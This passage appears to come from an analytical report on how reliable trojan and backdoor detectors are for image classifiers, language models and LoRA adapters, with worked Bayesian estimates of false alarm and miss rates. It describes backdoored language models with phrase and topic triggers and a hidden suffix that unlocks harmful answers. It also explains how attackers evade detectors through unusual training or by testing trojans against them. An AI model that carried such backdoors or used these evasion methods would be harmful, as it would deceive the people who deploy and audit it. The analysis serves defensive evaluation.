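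MM-BD flagged 2 of 10 clean models and 7 of 10 trojaned ones among models that classify point clouds, which are sets of points in space that represent objects such as cars and pedestrians. Flags were therefore only 3.5 times as common on trojaned models as on clean ones. On speech-command models, MM-BD flagged none of 10 clean models and all 10 trojaned ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that natural trojans may explain the weaker point-cloud result, because earlier researchers had found that a few inserted points could make clean point-cloud models misclassify many different objects. They didn't inspect the flagged models to check. Two false alarms in ten are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

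The clean object detectors that ODSCAN's developers scanned, and the clean Llama model that Microsoft's scanner nearly flagged, have similar weaknesses.

Natural trojans put a floor under α that a stricter threshold can't easily remove. Suppose 10% of clean models have one, and a detector flags 80% of those models and 2% of the other clean ones. Then

α = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8%

Without the natural trojans, α would be 2% and a flag could have a ratio of up to 50. With them, the limit is about 10. If the company raises the threshold until the ordinary false alarms disappear, α is still 8%, unless the threshold is so high that the detector also misses planted trojans of similar strength. Scanning again doesn't help, because the weakness is in the model and the detector will find it again.

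A benchmark can easily understate how often clean models cause false alarms. NIST used accuracy criteria to keep badly trained clean models out of TrojAI. Nobody screens uploads to a public repository this way, so badly trained models and their natural trojans are probably more common there.

A natural trojan is a false alarm if the company wants to know whether somebody planted a trojan. But an outsider who discovered a natural trojan could exploit it just as well as a planted one, so a company that mainly cares about being attacked might reject the model anyway. If it counts natural trojans as true positives, it should also include them in its prior.

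### A different learning rate

Downloaded language models are often fine-tuned from a well-known public model, so detectors can compare the suspect model with clean fine-tunes of the same original. These detectors depend on the clean fine-tunes being similar to the suspect model in ways unrelated to trojans.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a detector on clean models unlike those in the benchmark. This single-author preprint covers one artificial task and models of up to about half a billion parameters. The detector subtracts the weight changes of a clean reference fine-tune from those of the suspect. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the remaining difference acts on that token, in standard deviations above what pairs of clean fine-tunes produce. The model's score is the highest value across the early layers, and the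 threshold is the highest score among clean models reserved for setting it.

The detector raised no false alarms in the original tests, but those clean models all had the same training recipe. When Khilar added clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of them scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold, so the detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models in total.

The lower learning rate probably raised the score because of the subtraction. A lower learning rate moves the suspect's weights less, and if they have hardly changed, subtracting the reference's full-sized change leaves mostly the reference's own change with its sign reversed. This doesn't resemble the difference between two full-sized changes, which is what the detector treats as normal. Khilar gives this explanation for layers that haven't changed at all, and layers that have changed only a little should have a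 milder version of the same problem.

The remedy was to rescale each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean fine-tunes before subtracting. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every trojaned model in the test. The correction makes sense because the learning rate mainly affects the size of the changes. But Khilar tested it on the same six clean models that had revealed the problem, and no false alarms in six models is compatible with an α of up to 39%. Clean models could also differ in optimiser, number of training steps or data mixture, and rescaling wouldn't necessarily correct for those differences.

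### A different adapter rank

A LoRA adapter is a small set of add-on weights that people train instead of changing the whole model. Its rank limits how complex the change to each weight matrix can be, and a higher-rank adapter has more parameters. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and people routinely choose different ranks.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that make a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack the model. The trojaned ones label any prompt harmless if it contains a phrase citing a technical standard. The weight-analysis score is calculated by measuring the size of the change an adapter makes to each of the 196 modules it modifies, then taking the standard deviation of those sizes. Trojaned adapters get higher values because their changes are less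 even.

At rank 16, all 30 trojaned adapters scored above all 4 clean ones, giving an AUC of 1.000. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score, 10.52 × 10⁻⁵, and applied it to other ranks.

| Rank | Clean scores | Trojaned scores | Flagged at a threshold of 10.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 clean, 0 of 3 trojaned |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 clean, 30 of 30 trojaned |
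| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 clean, 3 of 3 trojaned |

The AUC is 1.000 at each of the three ranks, but the threshold is useless at two of them. At rank 32 the detector flags everything, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the prior. A pass at rank 8 is equally uninformative. Planting the trojan raised the score by about 4% on average at rank 16, while changing the rank moved it by more than 20%.

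The AUC also falls from 1 to 0.67 if the test population contains equal numbers of clean and trojaned adapters at each of the three ranks. A trojaned adapter of rank 8 outscores only the clean adapters of rank 8, one of rank 16 outscores the clean ones of ranks 8 and 16, and one of rank 32 outscores all the clean ones. The trojaned adapter therefore scores higher in 6 of the 9 equally likely pairings of ranks.

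This mismatch is easy to fix because the file that accompanies an adapter normally includes its rank, so the company can use a threshold for that rank. Other differences, such as in learning rate, may not be recorded anywhere.

Lelle's other detector, which studies behaviour, worked better when the base model changed. It places about 40 phrases in front of prompts and computes a score that rises when one phrase changes the classifier's answers much more than the others do. The threshold from the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.025. Clean adapters scored 0.015 for that model, 0.016 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.012 for a small Llama model. It makes sense that the threshold carried over, because a share of changed answers always lies between 0 and 1, while the size of a weight change depends on the architecture. But only two of the clean adapters came from other base models,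 so α for such models could be as high as 78% even if the detector passes both.

### Recalibrating on clean models of the same family

The general remedy is to collect clean models that resemble the suspect, run the detector on them and set the threshold from their scores. Lelle and Khilar both set the threshold at the highest clean score, which guarantees no false alarms on those models but doesn't make α zero.

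Suppose the company has n clean models and its own model is also clean and of exactly the same kind. Then each of the n+1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the company's model exceeds the threshold is 1/(n+1). This chance is 20% with the four clean adapters at rank 16, and 25% with the three at rank 8 or rank 32. Khilar's threshold for one of the architectures, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, depends on a single held-out clean model, so the chance is 50%.

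By the same formula, a company needs 19 clean models for an average false alarm rate of 5% and 99 for a rate of 1%. These rates are averages over many possible sets of clean models. A company that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold has an α below 1% needs the 299 clean models calculated earlier.

Training clean fine-tunes takes little compute when the adapters are small. Lelle's training set had 546 examples, and each adapter took 200 training steps. Khilar found that the clean fine-tunes didn't have to be for the same task as the suspect, which helps a company that doesn't have the original training data. That method needs at least five clean fine-tunes plus a reference to establish what normal scores look like, and further clean models to set the threshold.

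Scanning a model can take longer than training it. On the hardware Zhang and colleagues used, Neural Cleanse took about 800 seconds to scan a small CIFAR-10 model, so 299 scans would take about 67 hours. They estimate that scanning a model with 1,000 classes would take at least 100 times as long, so 299 of those scans would take more than 6,600 hours.

The number of clean models needed also depends on how much clean models vary within a family. Khilar found that weight changes in clean fine-tunes ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the typical size for one family of models, but from 0.60 to 1.27 times for the small Qwen model. A handful of clean models can represent the first family reasonably well, but not the second.

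With few clean models, a more detailed correction can make detection worse. Khilar tried dividing each layer's score by the highest value a clean model produced at that layer, because some layers are noisier than others. Two clean models gave values that differed by a factor of two to three at the same layer. After the correction, the method identified the trigger in 3 of 8 ordinary trojaned models, down from 8 of 8.

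Recalibration can also achieve the intended α but leave the detector almost unable to find trojans. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Lelle found that the random seed used in training affected the weight score more than the trojan did. Compared with the smaller model, the spread of clean scores was about twice as large, and the average effect of the trojan was about one-ninth as large. Calibrating on more clean adapters would have made the threshold more reliable but also raised it, so even more trojaned adapters would have gone undetected.

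This remedy may not be practical for every defender. Wang and colleagues designed MM-BD to work without clean models because, they argue, a defender with a clean classifier for the same task could use it instead of the suspect one. That argument is strong for a company that would have to train a full image classifier 99 times to check one download. It is weaker for adapters and fine-tunes, where the clean models can be small, do a different task, and be reused for every later download with the same base model and rank.

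## Missed trojans unlike those in the benchmark

Trojans that differ from the benchmark's raise the miss rate, β, and mostly weaken the evidence from passes, whereas clean models that differ from the benchmark's mostly weaken the evidence from flags. Suppose a detector has α and β of 5% on the benchmark but misses half of the trojans the company might meet. The likelihood ratio for a pass rises from 0.053 to 0.53, while the ratio for a flag falls only from 19 to 10. With a prior of 1%, a model that passes has a 0.53% chance of being trojaned instead of 0.05%.

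Benchmark designers measure β on trojans they planted with their own recipe. Other people's trojans may work less reliably, come from longer or shorter training, be in much larger models, or respond to a topic instead of a phrase. These differences can arise even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

NIST admitted a trojaned model to a TrojAI round only if the trojan worked well. Reese and colleagues give the criteria for two rounds. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a model needed an F1 score (the overlap between its answer and the expected one) above 0.75 on clean questions and above 0.75 for giving the planted answer to triggered ones. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger in a model needed an attack success rate above 95%, and the model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of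 general knowledge.

NIST has published a collection of models left over from the programme, including spares and models rejected for low accuracy or a low ASR. It warns that they might be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

A quality rule is sensible for a benchmark, since missing a trojan that never fires is a minor mistake. But many attackers don't need an ASR of 95%. Reese and colleagues point out that a lower rate may be enough if the model receives the trigger many times or has many users. If a trigger works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten triggered inputs succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who poisons public web data can't aim for a particular ASR, because somebody else trains the model.

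There is some theoretical reason to expect these trojans to be harder to detect. TrojAI researchers at Indiana University argue that the distance between a trojaned model's behaviour and a clean model's determines how detectable the trojan is. They proved an upper bound on this distance that shrinks when the trigger works on fewer inputs.

Reese and colleagues tested this on the rejected models. For the question-answering round, they took trojaned models that still did well on clean questions but scored below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most of these scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. They then ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 and compared its scores on these models with those on the clean models from the original test set. Because the clean models were the same, any change in AUC came from the trojaned models.

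The AUC fell for most detectors, but the median fall was less than 0.05. The fall wasn't noticeably larger for detectors with a high AUC in the original round, which suggests that teams hadn't overfitted to trojans that work well.

This is reassuring, though a small fall in AUC can come with a larger rise in β. If scores follow the equal-variance normal model and α is 5%, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the miss rate from 25% to 43% and the likelihood ratio for a pass from 0.26 to 0.46.

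Detectors did worse in the language-model round. Reese and colleagues ran each team's best detector on twelve rejected models that had kept their MMLU scores but in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%. Four of these detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the original test set. On the low-ASR models, their AUCs varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

Twelve models is a very small sample, and the original test set was no larger. If half of its models were trojaned, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would separate the two groups perfectly about 22% of the time, so some of the four detectors may never have been as good as their scores of 1.0 suggest. The low scores are also uncertain, since an observed AUC of 0.5 with 12 trojaned and 6 clean models is compatible with a true AUC of up to roughly 0.75. That would still be a large fall from 1.0, but the sample is too small to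 show which of the four detectors handles weak trojans best.

The question-answering detectors held up better even though their trojans worked much less often than those in the language-model round, where any ASR below 95% counted as low. ASR alone therefore doesn't predict β. The language-model detectors may have done worse because some of them, such as BAIT, measure how reliably a model continues the planted reply, which is harder to detect when the model has learned it imperfectly. Nobody has tested this explanation on enough models to confirm it.

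### How the attacker trained the trojan

Attackers also choose how much to train on the poisoned examples. TrojAI's language classifiers were trained with typical settings, with learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ and between 1% and 10% of the training data poisoned. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested settings slightly outside these ranges in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*.

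They planted trojans in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, using a film-review sentiment dataset and a hate-speech dataset. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each combination, they trained models at three intensities.

| Intensity | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | ASR reaches 70% |
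| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | after 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | ASR reaches 70% |

Yan and colleagues then ran three detectors on the models. PICCOLO and DBS search for triggers. The third, a meta-classifier trained on 100 models with TrojAI's typical settings, uses simple statistics of each layer's weights. On the hate-speech dataset, changing the training intensity cut the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%. In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both kinds of unusual training made trojans harder to detect than moderate training did.

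Aggressive training moves the weights much further from their starting point, so the trojaned models no longer resemble the ones that the meta-classifier learned from. It also teaches the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so a trigger search has no gradient to follow. After conservative training the gradient is still there, but the loss minimum at the trigger is shallow. In one case, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, against 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the right trigger would probably not recognise it.

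Yan and colleagues present these settings as a way to evade detectors. An attacker could easily choose them without thinking about detectors, because training for longer is an obvious way to make sure a trojan works.

Moderate training didn't guarantee detection either. On 140 TrojAI sentiment classifiers, half of them trojaned, PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones, so a trojaned model was about 0.2 times as likely to pass as a clean one. On Yan and colleagues' own film-review models, PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained trojans. If its false alarm rate was still 4%, trojaned and clean models were about equally likely to pass. A company that applied the TrojAI ratio to such a model would then divide its odds of a trojan by five, when a pass should have left them almost unchanged.

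These experiments cover one small model, and newer detectors may be less fragile. Khilar's method, which looks for trigger tokens in the weight changes of a fine-tuned model, still found the trigger when the trojaned models were trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate. But detection can also depend on parts of the training recipe that a benchmark designer might not think to vary. Reese and colleagues studied linear probes, simple classifiers that look for trojan behaviour in a model's internal activations, on models from the April 2024 round. When the planted reply came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned training examples, the best probes had an average AUC of 0.998. When the reply could come anywhere after the trigger, the average was 0.865. The placement of the reply affected detection more than the final ASR did.

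### New rounds and new architectures

TrojAI's successive rounds give some idea of how well a method works when the models change. Reese and colleagues list the AUCs that trigger-inversion teams reached in each round. On the sentiment classifiers of March 2021, Indiana University's method scored 0.95 and Purdue's 0.94. On another set of sentiment classifiers in April 2021, Purdue's method again scored 0.94, but Indiana's scored only 0.79. The number of labelled training models had also fallen from 1,656 to 48, so the change of models may not have been the only cause of Indiana's drop.

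Teams could adjust their detectors between rounds, but a company with a single unfamiliar model usually can't. A fairer test is to run a finished detector on new models. In one such test, BAIT, which its team had developed on the first version of the April 2024 round, scored an AUC of 1.00 on a revised version at the first attempt, with no tuning. Moving a detector to a different kind of model is harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt to each new domain.

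A detector can fail on a new architecture even when the task is the same. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) retrained Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier, which sends a suspect model a few tuned queries, on traffic-sign classifiers of three architectures, then tested it on those three and three others. The table gives its AUCs, and those of the paper's own detector, ArcGen, for trojans triggered by a patch.

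| Architecture | In the training set? | Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Xu and colleagues' method fails on new architectures because models of different architectures answer the same queries differently, even when all of them are clean. The classifier wasn't trained on these answers, so it can't distinguish the effects of a trojan from those of the architecture. ArcGen adds layers that transform the answers before the classifier uses them. During training, a second network learns to predict the architecture from the transformed answers, and the new layers are adjusted until its predictions fail. Training also makes the transformed answers more similar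 for models that have the same trojan but different architectures.

If the scores are normal with equal variances and the company can set a threshold that keeps α at 5%, this works quite well on MobileNetV2, where the ratio for a pass falls from 0.97 to 0.29. On EfficientNetB0 the ratio is still 0.94, so a pass provides almost no evidence.

The architectures in the training set have a large effect on ArcGen's AUC. When Yang and colleagues trained it on the simple network and SENet18, its AUC on EfficientNetB0 was 0.49. When they trained it on MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18, the AUC was 0.90. Adding the simple network to those three lowered it to 0.73. The company can't know in advance which combination suits its model unless it trains some trojaned models of the same architecture and tests the detector on them.

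ArcGen also transferred to a different kind of trigger. Its training trojans used random patches, some partly transparent. Yang and colleagues tested it on digit classifiers with a trigger that covers the whole image in faint stripes. Its AUC was 0.95 to 0.97 on architectures from the training set and 0.88 to 0.90 on new ones.

Detectors that need no reference models can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues also ran MM-BD, which compares a model's classes with each other, on three vision transformers, a newer type of image model. MM-BD's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, while ArcGen, trained only on convolutional networks, scored between 0.80 and 0.88.

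### Larger models

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large ones, where the trace of a trojan becomes statistically insignificant. A trojan may need only a small change to the weights regardless of model size, and larger models have more ordinary variation that can mask this change.

Khilar reports, citing Lelle, that the AUC of a weight-analysis method for detecting trojaned LoRA adapters fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Under the equal-variance normal model, an AUC of 0.65 means the detector catches about 14% of trojans at α = 5%. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.91, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is trojaned only from a prior of 1% to 0.9%.

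The decline probably depends on which features of the weights a detector uses. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 1.00 on adapters for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The detector computes five statistics for each of four weight matrices in one layer and combines the 20 numbers in a logistic regression. Most of the statistics measure how far a single direction dominates the adapter's change to the matrix.

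Khilar's method has not been properly tested on models with more than half a billion parameters. In smaller models, it usually ranks one of the trigger's tokens first. A cruder version, which omits the comparison with clean fine-tunes, ranked the trigger's tokens between 370th and 666th in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This may be only weak evidence about how the full method would do on larger models, because the cruder version also failed on two small models where the full method succeeded.

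Trigger inversion has held up better. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew. One such method, BAIT, averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The largest open models are much bigger than any of these. TrojAI's largest had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues write that models with tens and hundreds of billions are outpacing the development of defences. A model with 500 billion parameters is about 70 times as large as the one on which the adapter detector's AUC fell to 0.65. The BAIT tests included three closed OpenAI models of unpublished size, which is hardly enough to estimate β for a model that large. A company that scans such a model should treat a pass as weak evidence that it has no trojan until somebody has tested the detector on trojans in similar models.

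### Phrases, topics and styles

Many benchmark trojans in language models respond to a fixed string. An attacker could instead use a topic, an opinion or a writing style as the trigger, which users can express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a trojan of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answers by quoting Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a prompt expresses obsession with the series. Ordinary questions about the books don't trigger it.

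Microsoft's trigger-extraction scanner relies on models leaking their poisoned training data, so the researchers checked whether this model does. They had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trojan. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is on topic but wouldn't activate the trojan. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, so related texts were roughly 25 times rarer in its output than in its training data.

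The test covered only one trojan, one sampling setting and the first stage of Microsoft's scanner, so it doesn't establish the scanner's miss rate on topic triggers. That rate is probably high, though, because the scanner depends on recurring substrings, which a topic trigger doesn't have to produce.

The researchers' own detector has nearly the opposite weakness. It fine-tunes a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how far the two models still differ on other prompts. The clean model never learns the trojan, so the difference is large on prompts similar to the trigger. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it, although neither group activates the trojan.

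A memorised string of arbitrary characters has no such neighbours. The researchers don't expect their method to find a trigger like that from ordinary prompts alone. On two models with a secret suffix that unlocks harmful answers, the prompts with the largest differences were requests for help with things like bombs or cyberattacks. That suggests somebody had tampered with the model's refusals, but it doesn't reveal the suffix. The method also ranks prompts for a person to read and doesn't classify the model, so it has no α or β that a company could put into Bayes' rule.

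In images, too, the type of trigger can matter more than how well it works. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger and then uses an image generator to make it recognisable. They entered it in a 2024 competition on one image classifier with 16 trojans. A hundred people looked at the reconstructions and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options.

| Type of trigger (four of each) | ASR | Share of people who recognised FEUD's reconstruction |
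|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a smiley face | 92–98% | 59% |
| Object in the scene, such as a fork | 31–43% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image, such as jaguar print | 82–100% | 12.5% |

Random guessing would also give 12.5%. The styles worked almost every time and were unrecognisable, while the objects worked less than half the time and were mostly recognised. Most other competitors also did badly on styles. The competitors knew the model was trojaned, so these figures measure how well a method describes a trigger. A detector might notice that something is wrong without being able to describe it. Still, trigger inversion generally assumes that a trigger is small and consistent, and Reese and colleagues list more complex triggers among its limitations.

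A detector's benchmark score is weak evidence about how well it catches trigger types missing from the benchmark. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught all 50 trojaned adapters in the test set for each model, which puts the miss rate β below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But every trojaned adapter in the training and test sets had one of two triggers, the letters "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", so the bound applies only to new adapters with those triggers.

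Khilar ran a stricter test, writing down the whole method before inventing new trigger phrases. The method then identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models from two families, which is good evidence that it transfers to new wording. But the new triggers were all still short phrases at the start of the prompt, such as "Quartz ledger:", so the test isn't evidence about triggers that are topics.

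### The miss rate for a mixture of trojans

A company doesn't know which type of trojan its model might contain. If it can divide trojans into types that don't overlap, the miss rate it needs is an average:

β = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … = Σ wᵢβᵢ

Here βᵢ is the detector's miss rate on type i, and wᵢ is the probability that the model's trojan is of type i, assuming that it has one. The weights add up to 1. The formula leaves out the probability that the model has a trojan at all, because the prior already covers it.

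Suppose that 60% of trojans resemble the benchmark's and the detector misses 5% of them. Another 30% have an unusual training recipe or a low ASR, and the detector misses half. The other 10% respond to a topic, and the detector misses 95%. These numbers are invented, but the earlier results make each miss rate plausible. The average is

β = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.095 = 27.5%

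With α at 5%, the ratio for a pass is 0.275/0.95 = 0.29, compared with 0.05 from the benchmark alone. The ratio for a flag falls only from 19 to 14.5. The table shows how the result depends on the weights.

| Weights (benchmark-like, unusual training, topic) | β | Ratio for a pass | 1% prior after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 16% | 0.17 | 0.17% |
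| 60%, 30%, 10% | 27.5% | 0.29 | 0.29% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.53% |

Most misses come from the less common types of trojan. In the 60/30/10 case, benchmark-like trojans make up 60% of all trojans but account for only 3 of the 27.5 percentage points in β. Even if the detector caught all of them, β would still be 24.5%. Topic triggers alone contribute 9.5 points. To get from a prior of 1% to a posterior of 0.1% with this α, a company needs a β of at most 9.4%, so it couldn't reach its target even if the detector caught every other trojan.

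If the model has a trojan, passing the scan changes the probability that it is of type i from wᵢ to wᵢβᵢ/β. For the topic triggers, this probability rises from 10% to 0.095/0.275, or about 35%. For benchmark-like trojans, it falls from 60% to 11%.

Testers don't have to know every βᵢ precisely, because the formula multiplies an error in βᵢ by its weight. If topic triggers have a weight of 10% and the detector catches five out of five trojaned models that use them, β for that type is below 45% with 95% confidence, and the type contributes at most 4.5 points to the total instead of 9.5. Those five models might improve the estimate more than another hundred like the ones in the benchmark.

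### Where the weights could come from

The mix of trojans in a benchmark is no guide to the weights, because designers choose it to cover the cases that interest them.

Trojans discovered in real models would be a better source of weights if there were enough of them, but people tend to find the ones that are easiest to detect. In the 60/30/10 example, the trojans that the detector caught would be 79% benchmark-like, 21% unusually trained and 0.7% topic-triggered. Using those shares as weights would give an estimate of about 15% for β, roughly half the true value. The same bias presumably affects the few publicly known cases.

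That leaves judgement about who might have attacked the model and what they wanted. Someone who uploads trojaned models to a public repository for anybody to download probably uses published code with its default settings, so those trojans are likely to resemble the benchmark's. An attacker who poisons web pages doesn't control the training, so trojans with low success rates or odd recipes deserve more weight. An attacker who wants a model to mislead people about one political subject has a natural reason to use a topic as the trigger. The weights for a government's surveillance model should therefore differ from those for a random upload, as the priors do. If the attacker knows about the detector, the weights should also shift towards the types that are hard to detect.

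The company can again work out when its decision would change. Suppose its prior is 0.2% and its limit for deployment is 0.1%, so it needs a ratio of about 0.5 and a β of no more than 47%. If it still assumes that benchmark-like trojans are twice as common as unusually trained ones and gives topic triggers a weight of w, the formula becomes β = 0.20 + 0.75w. The model is then acceptable after a pass as long as w is below about 37%. The company may find it easier to judge whether more than a third of the trojans it might face have topic triggers than to defend an exact weight.

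## Attackers who know the detector

The miss rates so far are for trojans whose makers did not take the detector into account. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can scan trojaned models and release only those it doesn't flag. If every attacker did this, the detector would miss every trojan that reached a company, even if it had caught 95% of the trojans in a benchmark.

The miss rate β therefore depends on what attackers do after the developers publish the detector, and it can rise even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose a new detector misses 5% of the trojans in circulation. If a year later half of the trojans come from attackers who tested theirs against it, the miss rate will be far above 5%. A high place on a leaderboard probably speeds this up, because attackers gain most from evading widely used detectors. The false alarm rate α should stay about the same, since people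 who train clean models have no reason to respond to the detector.

### The share of adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker builds a trojan with knowledge of the detector. If a is the share of trojans that come from adaptive attackers, β₁ is the miss rate for those trojans and β₀ is the miss rate for all the others, then

β = (1−a)β₀ + aβ₁

This has the same form as the average over trojan types, and β₀ should already include the misses due to unusual training and topic triggers. But a benchmark can't supply β₁, because β₁ depends on how attackers respond to this detector.

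Suppose half of trojans come from adaptive attackers, and the detector misses 5% of other trojans (β₀) and 95% of adaptive ones (β₁). The overall miss rate β is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 50%. With a false-positive rate α of 5%, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.50/0.95 = 0.53, compared with 0.05 from the benchmark alone. A pass therefore lowers a 1% prior probability of a trojan to only 0.53%, compared with 0.05% from the benchmark alone.

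If adaptive trojans look exactly like clean models to the detector, it misses 95% of them, because it flags only 5%, as it does with clean models. An attacker who tests every model against the detector before release can push β₁ to 100%.

| Share of adaptive attackers (a) | β | Ratio for a pass | 1% prior after a pass | Ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05% | 19 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.10% | 18 |
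| 10% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.15% | 17 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.53% | 10 |
| 100% | 95% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1 |

Adaptive attackers weaken the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a flag. When half of attackers are adaptive and the rest are careless, a flag still multiplies the odds that a model has a trojan by 10. But careless attackers account for 95% of the trojans the detector catches and only 5% of those it misses.

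A small share of adaptive attackers, a, can change a decision. A company with a prior of 1% and a limit of 0.1% can accept a model after a pass only if a is below 4.9%. With a prior of 0.2% and the same limit, it can accept the model if a is at most about 47%.

Nobody has measured *a*, so it has to be judged, as the prior is. A capable adversary raises both, which makes a scan least useful for the models that most need one. For a random upload with a prior of 0.01% and an *a* of 10%, a pass lowers the probability of a trojan to 0.0015%. For a government's surveillance model with a prior of 10% and an *a* of 90%, a pass lowers it only to 9.1%.

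### Tests against adaptive attackers

Xu and colleagues tested their meta-classifier, which sends a model ten queries and judges the answers, against an attacker who knew the queries and all of the meta-classifier's parameters. The attacker's trojaned models always evaded detection, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success rate. This weakness could not be seen from the detector's average AUC of 97%.

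A hardened version of the detector sets the meta-classifier's parameters to secret random numbers and tunes only the queries. The attacker in this test knew the whole method but not the random numbers, so had to practise on a version with different ones. Across nine combinations of task and trojan, the average AUC was 0.96 on ordinary trojans and 0.89 under attack, where results ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

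*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition of the same name, held in 2022, with a track in which outside teams acted as attackers. Teams submitted 200 trojaned classifiers of handwritten digits, each with an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers ran three detectors on them, including Xu and colleagues' original meta-classifier, and scored each team by the highest AUC that any of the three reached. The score was 0.941 for ordinary trojans and 0.739 for the organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans. The winning team lowered it to 0.493, about the same as guessing.

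The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, where a defender could beat chance by reversing the verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' trojans after allowing for this. The meta-classifier performed at chance level even though the organisers had trained it on examples of the same trojans it was supposed to find.

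In 2026, Khilar attacked his own detector, which compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of clean fine-tunes and identifies a likely trigger token. The detector identified the trigger in 2 of 2 models before the attack, but in none when the attacker knew its formula, at each of four attack settings. The trojans still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. Another attacker, who knew only which layers the detector reads, reduced trigger recovery to 0 of 16.

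These are small tests. The first attack covered eight models but only two trigger designs, with a single training run for each combination. It also measured whether the method identifies the trigger, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. In all eight models the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, and it lost that rank only when the software combined the evidence into one answer. Khilar suggests reporting several candidates instead of one, but hasn't measured how often that would raise suspicion about clean models.

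Khilar's separate flagging score caught every trojaned model in a run that included several evasive attackers. Khilar doesn't list the attacker who knew the formula among them, so β₁ for this detector is unknown.

The table converts the AUCs from the other two tests into miss rates, assuming equal-variance normal scores and an α of 5%.

| Test | AUC | Miss rate | Ratio for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
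| Challenge detectors, ordinary trojans | 0.941 | 29% | 0.30 |
| Challenge detectors, best evasive trojans | 0.493 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Hardened meta-classifier, ordinary trojans (average) | 0.96 | 20% | 0.21 |
| Hardened meta-classifier, under attack (average) | 0.89 | 46% | 0.49 |

A test like this measures β₁ only for the attack that somebody tried. If the detector does badly, β₁ is high, but even if it does well, a better attacker might still beat it. Developers who attack their own detectors have little incentive to keep going until they succeed. Khilar is an exception. He tried three cleverer rules for choosing which layers to read, broke two of them with attacks that needed few resources, and expects the third to fail as well. All three rules depended on how much the suspect model's own weights had changed, which the attacker controls.

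### Provably undetectable trojans

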